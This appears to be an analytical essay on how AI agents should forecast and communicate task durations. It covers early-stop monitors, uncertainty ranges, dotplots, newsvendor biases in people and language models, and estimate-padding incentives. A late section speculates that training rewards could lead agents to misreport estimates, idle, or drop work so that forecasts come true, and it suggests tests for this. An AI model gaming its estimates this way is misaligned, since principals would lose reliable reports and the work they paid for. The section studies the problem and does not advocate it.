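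A monitor separate from the agent lets the principal choose how many runs that would have succeeded to risk stopping. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small language model to read the task and the agent's last eight steps, and set its alarm threshold to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. Across four agents, this saved 15–20% of all tokens. For one agent, Qwen3.6-27B, a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11%, so more than half of that agent's saving came from the fact that failing runs last longer.

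*Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a predictor that ends a run early once its confidence reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it ended 45% of runs early on one benchmark and 37% on another, saving 20% and 16% of the steps. Its predictions were right 84% and 90% of the time, so it was somewhat overconfident on the first benchmark.

Much of this apparent ability to predict a run's outcome may come from knowing which tasks are hard. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, examined 147,002 recorded runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same software problem. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors did no better than chance at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail on the same problem, even though agents had already run tests in 88% of the runs in the main dataset. By 60,000 tokens, the predictors did slightly better than chance,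 but fewer than a quarter of the runs in that dataset were still going.

If the principal's alternative to continuing is to give up, it makes no difference whether the task or the attempt is at fault, although forecasting the difficulty before the work started would have used less compute. The distinction matters if the alternative is to try again, because a hard task will still be hard. Srinivasan and colleagues compared continuing with restarting from scratch under a shared token limit. In 216 of 224 settings, continuing did at least as well on both success and cost and better on one of them. Wang and colleagues also found that fresh restarts barely helped, raising Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new attempt could use the old one's code, the rate reached 71.8%, with 44% more tokens than a single attempt.

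### When to tell the principal

If the agent messages the person instead of stopping, a false alarm takes some of the person's attention but doesn't lose the work. None of these studies tested such messages, but this tradeoff suggests that the agent should send one when the expected benefit of a changed decision outweighs the disruption to the person.

The principal who reserved servers for 16.6 days loses $4,000 for each day of overrun and $1,000 for each idle day, and can still add days at the ordinary price. If the migration is unfinished on day 5, moving the target to the new P80 saves about $70 on average. If it is still unfinished on day 10, the move saves $2,200, and on day 15 it saves $11,800. If an interruption costs $200, the agent should not interrupt the principal on day 5 but should do so by day 10.

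Waiting longer gives the agent more certainty but may leave the principal unable to act. If the server company needs five days' notice, the last useful time to send a warning is between days 11 and 12, when the warning is worth about $4,000. The agent therefore needs to know how much notice each decision requires, and it can work out the date of its last useful warning before it starts work.

The retailer needs a warning while it can still return to the old database. Suppose it begins the migration 24 days before its busiest weekend and would need four days to go back, so it must decide on day 20 whether to continue. If the migration is still running then, it has a 42% chance of finishing in time. With $100,000 at stake, continuing has an expected loss of $58,000, and the retailer should turn back if that would cost less. A message on day 23 saying that the job will almost certainly be late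 would be more accurate, but the retailer would no longer have time to turn back.

The alarm threshold also affects how many alarms are false. At Wang and colleagues' 5% setting, 100 runs by Qwen3.6-27B would produce about 13 alarms, 3 of them false, and the alarms would catch fewer than a third of the failures. The 25% setting would produce 39 alarms, 16 of them false, and catch two-thirds of the failures. A principal who could lose a season's revenue might accept that many false alarms, but one supervising hundreds of small jobs would probably start ignoring the alarms.

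More frequent checks make a false alarm more likely unless the threshold accounts for the number of checks. If an agent checks a run 20 times and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64% when the checks are independent. Successive checks of one run are usually correlated, which would lower the figure, but it could still be far above 5%. Wang and colleagues avoided this by counting false alarms over whole runs. An agent's developer can do the same by replaying records of finished runs and choosing a threshold that raises a false alarm in acceptably few of them.

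## Whether people trust and follow advice given as a range

When researchers have varied an adviser's manner separately from the forecast, people have mostly objected to a hesitant manner and not to a range. Many planners, though, expect a principal to want one confident number and to think less of anyone who hedges. Their fear seems to have some basis, given the software managers who preferred developers with narrow ranges even when the wide ranges had the better record. If most principals share that preference, an agent that reports honest quantiles will lose out to one that just says "10 days".

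### Why confident advisers do well

The "confidence heuristic" is the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. In Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), Stone explains that extreme probabilities impress people and can change their view of how often the adviser is right.

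Advisers who sell their advice can profit from people's preference for confidence, as Radzevick and Moore (2011) found in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes one such experiment, in which volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four advisers, knowing how confident each adviser was but not which weights they favoured. The more confident advisers sold more, and the advisers' answers became more precise over the rounds. This increase in precision disappeared when buyers could only take or refuse a single adviser's advice, though Radzevick and Moore found that overconfidence helped sales there too. A principal who collects forecasts from several agents and hires the most precise one creates the same kind of market.

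However, none of these experiments compared a range with a single number. Both advisers in Price and Stone's experiment gave probabilities, and the buyers in the weight-guessing game chose between degrees of confidence.

The heuristic also fails for some people. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, to identify people who think before answering. These people saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seemed very certain. Advisers also seemed more expert if their confidence varied from one forecast to the next, even when it was lower on average. An agent that gives narrow ranges for routine jobs and wide ones for unfamiliar jobs might therefore gain credibility, as long as the principal sees several of its forecasts.

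### Hesitant advisers and uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants that separated the effect of an adviser's manner from the effect of the advice itself. In most of them, people forecast sports results after reading advice based on betting markets. Some advisers began with "I am not sure, but". Separately, some gave a definite prediction, while others gave a probability or a range. For example, an adviser might say that the two teams would score between 197 and 217 points in total (Chicago Booth Review, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, 2020). The ratings below are from results quoted in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by an economist who forecasts population for local councils.

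| Wording | Rating compared with advice that lacked it |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but..." | Lower |
| "I am very confident that..." | Higher |
| "will probably win" | Lower than a flat prediction |
| A range of outcomes | No lower than a flat prediction |
| "a 57% chance" | Higher than a flat prediction |

In two further studies, participants had to choose between advisers. When one adviser gave a prediction with no stated uncertainty and the other gave an approximate probability, more than 80% chose the one who gave the probability, whichever adviser came first.

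People also liked probabilities better when they were high, which fits Price and Stone's results. They may therefore prefer the same migration forecast as "a 90% chance of finishing within 21.6 days" rather than "a 50% chance of finishing within 10 days". They would probably like "I'm not sure, but I think 10 days" least, and it is also the least informative of the three.

### Whether people act on the advice

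People can rate advice highly without using it. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons measured use directly in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Participants made their own forecast, then saw an adviser's best guess, either alone or with a 75%, 90% or 95% interval around it. In ten of the studies, they then submitted either their own forecast or the adviser's, and accurate forecasts earned a bonus. The table shows how often they chose the adviser's.

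| Forecast | Adviser | Best guess alone | With a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball points | Statistical model | 32.3% | 35.4% |
| Basketball points | Statistical model | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| Basketball points (one choice for all games) | Statistical model | 10.4% | 17.5% |
| Baseball hits | Statistical model | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Baseball hits | Statistical model | 39.6% | 40.5% |
| Baseball hits | Human | 31.1% | 35.4% |
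| Baseball hits | Statistical model | 30.1% | 32.4% |
| Football points | Statistical model | 35.3% | 39.1% |
| Football points | Statistical model | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Other people's preferences | Human | 34.8% | 40.6% (75% range), 40.8% (95% range) |

In the other two studies, participants could revise their own forecasts. When shown a range, they moved 32% of the way towards the model's guess for football scores, compared with 30% without one. For deaths from COVID-19, they moved 52% of the way with a range and 48% without.

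Giving a range increased use of the advice in 11 of the 12 studies, and seven of those increases were statistically significant. In the sports studies, the increase was typically about 3 percentage points. The exception was the first baseball study, where the range lowered use of the advice by 1 point. If the true effect were a 3-point increase, a study of that size would still show a decrease about 6% of the time, so one such result in twelve is unsurprising.

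Ten of the studies used a statistical model as the adviser, which makes them more relevant to AI agents than most research on advice. The two with a human adviser also showed clear gains, so the effect doesn't depend on people expecting a machine to give ranges. But the gains are small compared with people's general reluctance to take advice. Even when given a range, participants usually kept their own forecast, although the model was more accurate on average in every study designed to give good advice.

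A range also makes bad advice more persuasive. In the baseball study with a human adviser, adding a range led more people to follow the adviser, even though the adviser's best guesses were random and participants' own forecasts were better. In another baseball study, adding a range had about the same effect on good advice as on random advice. A principal might therefore trust an agent more because it gives a range, even if the agent has done nothing to calibrate that range.

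Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people trust a forecast more when it acknowledges uncertainty they already know about. In the study of other people's preferences, participants rated the same best guess as more accurate when it came with a range. People may also use the range to check their own forecast. In the same study, seeing the range raised use of the advice from 36% to 46% among participants whose own forecast fell outside the 95% range. Among those whose forecast fell inside it, use fell from 32% to 28%, though that drop could be due to chance. The COVID-19 study showed the same pattern, and its drop was statistically significant.

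This could be a problem for wide planning ranges. A principal who hopes to finish the migration in 8 days will see that 8 is inside the 80% interval of 4.6 to 21.6 days and may keep it as the target, even though the chance of finishing by then is only about 35%. If the agent knows what date the principal has in mind, it should give the probability of meeting that date along with the range.

### Numbers, words and plus-or-minus signs

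The form of the range matters too. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested several forms. In the first, people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some participants also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

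Across the four experiments, the verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and the numerical range lowered it by 0.15. The verbal statement also slightly lowered trust in the people who produced the number, while the range had almost no effect on trust in them. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since readers who took it as exact have learned that it is uncertain.

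The third experiment compared more formats, using a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000. Trust held up when the range followed the estimate, as in "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)". It fell when people saw only the range, or "116,000 (±99,000)". The plus-or-minus form did no significant harm in the fourth experiment, which used immigration figures, so the evidence against it is weaker. "An estimated 116,000" did not reduce trust, but readers saw the number as no less certain than one without a qualifier. An agent that writes "an estimated 10 days" has therefore probably not told the principal about the risk. Writing "10 days, with an 80% chance of between 4.6 and 21.6" is safer.

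The researchers then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Some read that the rate had risen to 3.9%, some "an estimated 3.9%", and some "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as the other readers did. However, these readers already trusted the statisticians, and the range was narrow. All five experiments concerned existing facts, not forecasts about a task that somebody had to plan around.

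### Language models that state their uncertainty

People might respond differently to an AI agent than to a statistician or a sports model. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. People who also saw a percentage showing how uncertain the whole answer was agreed with the model 66% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw only the answer. Their accuracy wasn't significantly different either, but they were less confident in their own final answers (4.09 out of 5, compared with 4.25).

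With 48 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the 3 points in the sports studies. The percentages came from the model, and Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that overconfidence made them less useful. A score for a yes-or-no answer is also different from a range of days.

Two displays that gave more detail about uncertainty changed people's behaviour without improving their accuracy. Shading individual words by their uncertainty raised agreement with the model to 73%. When shown the uncertainty of each reasoning step, people opened a link to check the answer on 32% of questions, down from 56%. This drop in checking is a reason to be cautious about attaching a separate range to every step of a plan.

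*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 participants. People became more confident after seeing a model's answer, and the increase seemed especially large when they also saw the model's stated confidence. People may adopt some of the confidence or doubt that a model displays. If so, an agent that gives overly narrow ranges would make the person it plans for overconfident too.

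*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, argues that people will find a model's uncertainty intuitive and trustworthy only if the model imitates human wording to some degree. The experiments on verbal hedges are a reason to keep the numbers alongside any such wording. But Kim and colleagues found, as summarised by Villavicencio and colleagues, that the hedge "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model's wrong answers. An agent with no basis for its quantiles should therefore say so plainly, even if the principal trusts it less.

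### Wide ranges, repeated jobs and high stakes

An honest range for a plan is often wider than the ranges in these experiments. The width of the migration's 80% interval is 1.7 times the median. In Gaertig and Simmons's football example, a best guess of 45 points came with a range of 30 to 60, a width of two-thirds of the guess. Doubling the width of the range made little difference to trust in one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments. Going from a 75% to a 95% range made no difference to how much people used advice about other people's preferences.

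The unemployment range of 17,000 to 215,000 is the closest match, since it is also 1.7 times as wide as its estimate. Showing that range alongside the estimate did not detectably reduce trust. But if agents' forecasts of long jobs are as uncertain as their forecasts of short tasks, the migration's range would be 2 to 47 days. None of these experiments used a range that wide, and a principal could reasonably find it useless.

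Most principals will use an agent more than once, but participants in the 2023 studies never learned how their forecasts had turned out. Some saw the adviser's past forecasts beside the results, which didn't change the effect of the range, but seeing a track record is different from missing a deadline after relying on a P80. Gaertig and Simmons note earlier findings that people prefer overconfident advisers mainly when they can't easily check accuracy, so people might come to prefer an agent that is honest about its uncertainty as they gain experience with it.

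However, it might take a while to tell an honest agent from an overconfident one by their track records. Suppose the honest agent's 80% intervals contain 80% of outcomes and the overconfident agent's contain only 48%. After five independent migrations each, there is a 78% chance that the honest agent has the better record, a 14% chance of a tie and a 7% chance that the overconfident agent is ahead. Even if the honest agent has the better record, the principal may prefer the narrower ranges, as the software managers did.

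The stakes in the sports studies were also low, with bonuses of at most $3.50. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people facing medical decisions may tolerate uncertainty less and prefer an expert who adds a clear recommendation. The same may be true of a retailer with a season's revenue at risk.

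## Whether people choose better targets when they see quantiles

A principal can trust a forecast and still choose a poor target from it, so a good test of a display is how much people gain or lose from the decisions they make with it. In experiments that measure this, some displays clearly improve decisions. But even people who know the probabilities and the costs tend to choose targets too close to the average, and some language models do the same.

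### How a quantile dotplot works

A quantile dotplot shows a forecast as a small number of equally likely outcomes, each shown as a dot. Kay, Kola and colleagues designed it to show bus arrival times on phone screens (*When (ish) is My Bus?*, 2016). Sampling 20 outcomes at random would give a different picture each time, so they used evenly spaced quantiles. For the migration, the 20 quantiles could be P2.5, P7.5 and so on up to P97.5, which run from 3.1 to 32.4 days. The plot below is turned on its side, with the outcomes grouped into five-day periods.

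| Duration (days) | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | ●● |
| 5 to 10 | ●●●●●●●● |
| 10 to 15 | ●●●●● |
| 15 to 20 | ●●● |
| 20 to 25 | ● |
| 25 to 30 | |
| 30 to 35 | ● |

A principal reads the plot by counting dots. Five of the 20 dots are beyond day 15, so the chance of taking longer than that is about 25%. Someone who can accept being late one time in five counts back four dots, starting with the longest outcome. The fourth dot is at 17.5 days and the fifth at 15.7, so the target belongs between them. The exact P80 is 16.6 days. A more cautious principal can count back only one or two dots on the same plot.

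Kay and colleagues asked 541 people, most of whom already used a bus app, to read probabilities from several displays. When the true probability was 50%, answers from a 20-dot plot had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points and were about 1.15 times as precise as answers from a smooth density curve. A plot with 100 dots was no better than the curve, perhaps because people didn't want to count so many.

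Misreading a plot by about 10 percentile points often raises the expected cost only modestly. For the principal who loses $4,000 per day of overrun and $1,000 per idle day, choosing the P70 when aiming for the P80 raises the expected cost by 6%, and choosing the P90 raises it by 11%.

### Catching a bus for money

People can read a probability correctly and still decide badly, so Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested people's decisions in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. They paid 408 people online to decide when to arrive at a bus stop. In one scenario, participants earned 8 coins for each minute watching television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute waiting at the stop. Leaving later meant more television and less waiting, but a higher chance of missing the bus. Participants received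 a fixed $1.25 plus a bonus of $0.96 to $2.40 based on their coins.

Each participant used one of ten displays to make 40 decisions and learned after each decision when the bus had come. The researchers scored each decision by its average payoff over all possible arrival times, as a share of the best average payoff available. A foolish risk therefore scored badly even if the participant happened to catch the bus.

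| Display | Decisions by the last trial |
|---|---|
| Dotplot with 50 dots | 97% of the best payoff |
| Curve of the chance of still catching the bus | Nearly as good |
| Dotplot with 20 dots | Nearly as good |
| Text giving a time the bus had a 99% chance of not beating | About the same as 20 dots, but less consistent |
| The same text for a 60% chance | Slightly below 20 dots |
| Density curve | Below the dotplots |
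| Density curve with the middle 50% marked | Below the dotplots |
| Bars for the 50% and 95% intervals | Below the dotplots |
| The same text for an 85% chance | Little better than no uncertainty |
| Most likely arrival time only | About 92% of the best payoff |

People who saw 50 dots scored 5 percentage points higher than people who saw no uncertainty information, with a 95% interval of 2 to 8. This reduced the gap to the best payoff from about 8% to 3%. A person's own scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 3 points for someone who saw 50 dots and about 7 for someone who saw only the most likely time.

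Much of this advantage seems to have come from practice. People who saw the best displays improved their average scores by about 5 points over the 40 trials, while people without uncertainty information hardly improved. A principal planning a migration won't get that much practice, because 40 migrations averaging 12 days each would take 480 days.

Among the text versions that gave one probability, the 85% version did worse than both the 60% and the 99% versions. Simply using the stated time as a target wouldn't produce this result, because the version furthest from the best level would then do worst, and the middle of three levels can never be the furthest. Fernandes and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people may read 85% as almost certain and take too much risk, while a figure as low as 60% makes them cautious.

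They also point out that someone who sees only one level can't easily adapt it to a different situation, and they don't expect 60% or 99% to work better than 85% in every situation. An agent that gave every principal a P80 would create the same problem, since a P80 suits the server reservation but not the retailer's fixed deadline.

The bus task resembles the retailer's problem more than it resembles the server reservation, because missing a bus by one minute is about as bad as missing it by three. The simulated buses also followed the displayed distributions exactly. If an agent's quantiles are too narrow, the principal will choose the wrong target even with a clearer display.

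### Simulating a person's own plan

A display can also change the estimate itself. Koval and Jansen asked 145 people how long it would take them to fetch three items from a nearby grocery store. Participants then gave ranges for five steps of the trip and for eight possible surprises (four delays and four time-savers), and said how often each surprise happens. They estimated the trip time again, saw a quantile dotplot of trips simulated from their answers, and then estimated a third time.

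Thinking about steps and surprises raised estimates by an average of 20%. Seeing the plot raised them by another 83% on average, although the average rise from first estimate to last was only 70%. Averages of percentage changes don't add up to the average total change, and a few people multiplied their estimates several times over, so the exact sizes aren't reliable. The plot still had the larger effect when Koval and Jansen left out the extreme answers. About a quarter of participants never changed their estimate.

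The plot also made people's ranges more consistent with their own beliefs. The ranges were supposed to contain 95% of trips, but participants' first ranges contained fewer than half of the trips simulated from their own answers, and many contained none. Their final ranges contained far more, though many still fell well short of 95%. Plots with 20 and 50 dots worked equally well.

These changes show that participants became less optimistic, but not necessarily more accurate, because nobody made the trip. The five steps alone added up to less than participants' first estimates, so the longer simulated times probably came from the surprises. If participants exaggerated how often surprises happen, the simulation would have made their estimates too high.

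In a second task, participants chose when to leave home to do the shopping and catch a 4 p.m. train. They could try any departure time and read how often they would miss the train and how long they would wait on average. Some used a plain slider and others used a chart of the two quantities. Both groups ended up with fewer missed trains and only slightly longer waits. The chart added no measurable benefit over the slider and its text, and people took 122 seconds to decide with the chart, compared with 79 with the slider.

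Text can therefore work well if the principal can ask about any target. Six of the 63 people who used the chart made a new kind of mistake by choosing the time where its two lines crossed. One line showed minutes and the other a probability, so where they crossed depended only on how the designers had scaled the axes.

### The pull towards the average

In the newsvendor problem, researchers can tell people the exact demand distribution and costs, then compare the order they choose with the best one. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, gave this task to 34 business students. Demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, and each unit sold for 12 francs. When a unit cost 3 francs, a missed sale lost 9 francs and a leftover unit lost 3, so the critical ratio was 0.75 and the best order was 225. When a unit cost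 9 francs, the ratio was 0.25 and the best order was 75.

Students made 15 decisions at each cost and saw the result of each. Before deciding, they could look up the chance of selling out and the full range of profits for any order they were considering. Their orders still fell between the best order and the average demand of 150. Davis and Flicker (2023), in *Replication Report for “Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem”*, repeated the experiment with 40 students at each of two universities and found the same pattern.

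| Participants | Average order when 225 was best | Average order when 75 was best |
|---|---|---|
| Schweitzer and Cachon, first experiment | 177 | 134 |
| Schweitzer and Cachon, students who had studied the problem | 187 | 142 |
| Davis and Flicker, Cornell University | 196 | 131 |
| Davis and Flicker, University of Texas at Dallas | 178 | 135 |

Of the two mistakes in the first experiment, the average order of 177 gave up only 5% of the available profit, while the average order of 134 gave up 61%. By the measure used in the bus experiment, the students would have scored 95% and 39%. A score of 97% with a dotplot therefore doesn't prove that people had learned to balance the costs, since a poor choice can also score well when the payoff curve is flat. The bus experiment does show that some displays work better than others. The newsvendor experiments had no group that saw less information,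 so they show that the information wasn't enough, but not how much it helped.

Several familiar explanations for the pull fail because they predict errors in only one direction. Someone who dislikes risk or waste would order too little at both costs, and someone who hates running out would order too much at both. Another possible explanation was that people avoid risk when they stand to gain but seek it when they stand to lose. Schweitzer and Cachon tested this by raising demand to between 901 and 1,200, so that every order made a profit, and the pull remained.

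Two explanations remained. People may start from average demand and adjust too little, or they may want to avoid ordering an amount that turns out to be far from actual demand. *Newsvendor “Pull-to-Center” Effect* describes a third, in which people give too much weight to the latest outcome. If the best order is low, the latest demand will usually have been higher, so the buyer is tempted to order more next time. This can't be the whole cause, because the first orders, placed before any feedback, already averaged 178 and 140.

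The averages also hide large differences between people. *Newsvendor pull-to-center reconsidered* (2014) examined individual decisions and found that most people don't show the pull that appears in the group average. An agent therefore shouldn't correct for the pull by moving every principal's chosen target by a fixed amount.

In the first experiment, students moved about 36% of the way from the average to the best order when shortages were costly, and 21% when leftovers were costly. If principals planning the migration did the same, they would start from the mean of 12.0 days and move those same fractions of the way to the best target.

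| Costs | Best target | Target after partial adjustment | Extra expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrun day $4,000, idle day $1,000 | 16.6 days | 13.6 days | 6% |
| Overrun day $1,000, idle day $4,000 | 6.0 days | 10.7 days | 56% |

The principal who should accept frequent overruns loses far more from the habit and probably needs more help than a display provides. The display may be good enough for the other principal.

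### Whether training and experience help

The students in Schweitzer and Cachon's second experiment had taken a two-hour class on the problem the year before, which covered the formula for the best order. Their orders were still about as far off as those of students in the first experiment. Some may have forgotten the formula, or known the best order and preferred a different one.

Professional experience doesn't remove the pull either. Davis and Flicker cite a finding by Bolton and colleagues that purchasing managers show it too. They also cite experiments by Bolton and Katok in which it persisted over 100 rounds, with only three orders to choose from, and when participants received information about the expected profit from every option. The last result suggests that a table of targets and expected costs may not be enough.

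Much more intensive practice may work. *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* reports laboratory experiments in which participants saw outcomes almost continuously. With enough experience, the pull toward the center shrank substantially or disappeared, and some of the improvement carried over to the ordinary version of the task. Seeing many outcomes of the same decision seemed to matter more than trying many different decisions.

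An agent could offer similar practice before a migration by simulating hundreds of outcomes and showing the consequences of a chosen target in each. This would be worthwhile mainly for a principal who often makes the same kind of decision. For a single migration, calculating the target would be quicker.

### Language models on the same task

If the agent chooses the target itself, its judgement matters as much as the principal's. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave Schweitzer and Cachon's task to three older models.

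| Model | Average order when 225 was best | Average order when 75 was best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

The models seem to disregard the costs, though Liu and colleagues describe their behavior as a stronger form of the human bias. People with a bias towards the average would order between 75 and 150 when leftovers are expensive, but all three models ordered more than 150. At those prices, any order much above 150 loses money on average. LLaMA-8B even ordered more when leftovers were expensive than when they were cheap.

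Liu and colleagues also report that GPT-4o came close to the best orders when demand followed a lognormal distribution. The best orders were 165 and 135, both near the middle, so a model could do fairly well even if its orders barely depended on costs. GPT-4 ordered 168 and 164 in the same two cases. The biases persisted when the researchers included the formula for the best order in the prompt.

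Some models did better in other tests. In Zhao, Xie and colleagues' *AIM-Bench* (2025), most of the five models showed human-like biases, but GPT-4.1 and a Gemini 2.5 model overcame them on the newsvendor task. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models without special instructions consistently ordered close to the best quantity, while people's orders varied widely. A principal can't assume that a model will weigh the costs correctly just because it can state the formula, or that it will fail because older models did.

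The newest of these tests, in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), used a harder problem, with 1,320 cases in which a shop reorders stock over many periods while demand shifts and some deliveries never arrive. It compared four ways of using Gemini 3 Flash and a standard formula that sets the stock level from past demand and the critical ratio. Higher scores are better.

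| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 |
| Model alone | 0.494 |
| Formula, using the model's forecasts | 0.501 |
| Model, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.538 |

The model detected changes in demand and missing deliveries better than the formula, which was more reliable at arithmetic. Baek and colleagues also found signs that models working alone adjusted too little to the costs of having too much or too little stock. But putting the model's forecasts into the formula scored only 0.007 higher than letting the model decide, less than the 0.018 margin of error on each score. The clear gain came from giving the model a calculated recommendation and letting it depart from that recommendation when there was reason to.

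### When the agent should calculate the target

A display is enough when the principal can't estimate even roughly how much being late or early would cost, as when an overrun would mainly damage a customer's goodwill. It also works when decisions are frequent and the results come back quickly, as with the buses. For a principal like the one with the servers, a target somewhat too close to the mean does little harm. In these cases, the agent should show a dotplot or let the principal ask about any date.

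If the principal can state the costs, even roughly, the agent should also calculate the target. When idle days cost four times as much as overrun days, misjudging that ratio by a factor of two adds 4% to 7% to the expected cost of the migration. Adjusting as little as the students did would add 56%. Schweitzer and Cachon propose the same division of work for firms, with managers supplying the forecast and a fixed rule converting it into an order. They didn't test the proposal, but they cite a study by Fisher and Raman in which an algorithm based on the newsvendor problem raised a clothing manufacturer's profits by about 60% over its managers' unaided decisions. Because models handle these costs unevenly, the agent should run the formula as code instead of estimating the target.

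A recommended target shouldn't replace the quantiles, because people may stop following advice that they can't check. Kay and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Those who saw probabilities made better decisions than those who were only told the best choice. Kay and colleagues explain that the best choice will sometimes be a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, and that people may ignore the advice after this happens a few times. The same could easily happen with a P80. The first four migrations have a 41% chance of all finishing early, and a principal who saw only the target might decide that the agent was padding it.

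The principal may also know something that the agent has missed, so it helps to let them make the final decision. Baek and colleagues had 69 people play the inventory game in a classroom. Participants who saw the model's recommendation and its reasoning before making each order scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the model alone, and they did especially well when the model had failed to notice a lost delivery. When the model placed the orders and people could only give it general guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464. If the same holds for planning, a principal should approve each target rather than only give the agent a general policy, at least while there are few enough jobs to make that practical.

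## Incentives to pad or understate an estimate

Calculating the best target from the principal's costs only works if the planner reports honest quantiles, and planners can often benefit from misreporting them. Even with a perfect private forecast, a planner who is blamed only for overruns has an incentive to report a high quantile, and one who mainly needs the plan approved has an incentive to report a low one.

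### How a reward picks the quantile

Suppose a planner loses *k*, in blame or in money, for each day the migration runs past the estimate. The planner also loses *e* for each day on the estimate itself, because long estimates put approvers off. Adding a day costs *e* for certain and saves *k* only if the job would still be running, which has probability 1 − F(t). The planner gains by adding days until the two are equal:

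k × (1 − F(t)) = e, which gives F(t) = 1 − e/k.

The table shows what this planner would report for the migration and how much a principal would lose by using that estimate as the target, if each day of overrun costs $4,000 and each idle day costs $1,000.

| *e* as a share of *k* | Reported quantile | Days | Principal's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | P95 | 26.8 | $17,000 |
| 20% | P80 | 16.6 | $12,200 |
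| 50% | P50 | 10.0 | $16,500 |
| 80% | P20 | 6.0 | $25,300 |

The planner knows the same distribution in every row. The P80 suits this principal only by coincidence, because if approvers became twice as impatient, the same planner would report the P60, 11.6 days. If nobody minds a long estimate, the planner does best by giving the longest one that anyone will believe, and if a day on the estimate counts against the planner as much as a day of overrun, it does best by giving the shortest.

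Asking for quantiles doesn't remove the rewards for padding or understating an estimate, since a planner can move the P50, P80 and P90 earlier or later together. But it makes the bias easier to detect from a record of outcomes. If tasks finish within their P80 estimates 97% of the time, those estimates are padded. A bare "20 days" can't be checked this way because it doesn't specify how often the work should finish by then.

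People respond to pressure to pad estimates and to pressure to understate them. In a study by Grimstad and colleagues, some planners quietly added a reserve or worked back from an agreed price.

### Agents trained on approval or on their own estimates

The same arithmetic suggests two conjectures about AI agents. If training rewards an agent when users approve its plan, and users judge the plan before work starts, an overrun doesn't reduce the reward, but a long estimate may make approval less likely. Training would then favour low estimates. If training instead rewards finishing within the agent's own estimate, a long estimate carries no penalty, and training would favour padding. The agent could also make its estimate come true by idling until the time is up, or by dropping part of the work when it runs late.

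Evidence supports some of the steps in this argument. Park and colleagues found that a model's ranges were far less reliable after training with a squared-error reward than with a CRPS reward, so training rewards do change forecasts. Software managers strongly preferred developers who gave narrow ranges, so approval may well favour false precision. GPT-6 Astra sometimes paused until a requested period was over, but it had been told to use the full time and was not protecting an estimate of its own.

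The errors researchers have measured don't fully match either prediction. An agent seeking approval would overstate its chance of success and understate its token use, and agents do both. It would also understate how long it will take, but in the largest test agents mostly overstated this. The tests didn't vary the models' training rewards, so they can't show whether rewards caused any of these errors.

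A developer could test whether the reward leads a model to pad or understate its estimates by training copies that differ only in the reward and asking them to estimate the same jobs. A principal could run an easier check by telling an agent that some plans still need approval and that others already have it. If the agent gave lower estimates for similar jobs when approval was pending, it would be adjusting its estimates to suit the audience.

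### The Soviet bonus formula

Soviet planners had to deal with padding across a whole economy. Under ordinary bonus schemes, a factory manager gained by persuading superiors that output would be low, because a low target was easier to beat. A reform that began in 1971 made the bonus depend on the target as well as the result, and Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out how a manager should respond. The scheme had three stages:

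1. The planners set a tentative target *T*, a tentative bonus *B* and three bonus rates, α, β and γ.
2. The manager chose a target *t*. Each unit above *T* raised the planned bonus by β, and each unit below *T* lowered it by β.
3. Once output *y* was known, each unit above *t* added α to the bonus, and each unit short of *t* subtracted γ.

The final bonus was therefore

- B + β × (t − T) + α × (y − t) if the factory met its target
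- B + β × (t − T) − γ × (t − y) if it fell short.

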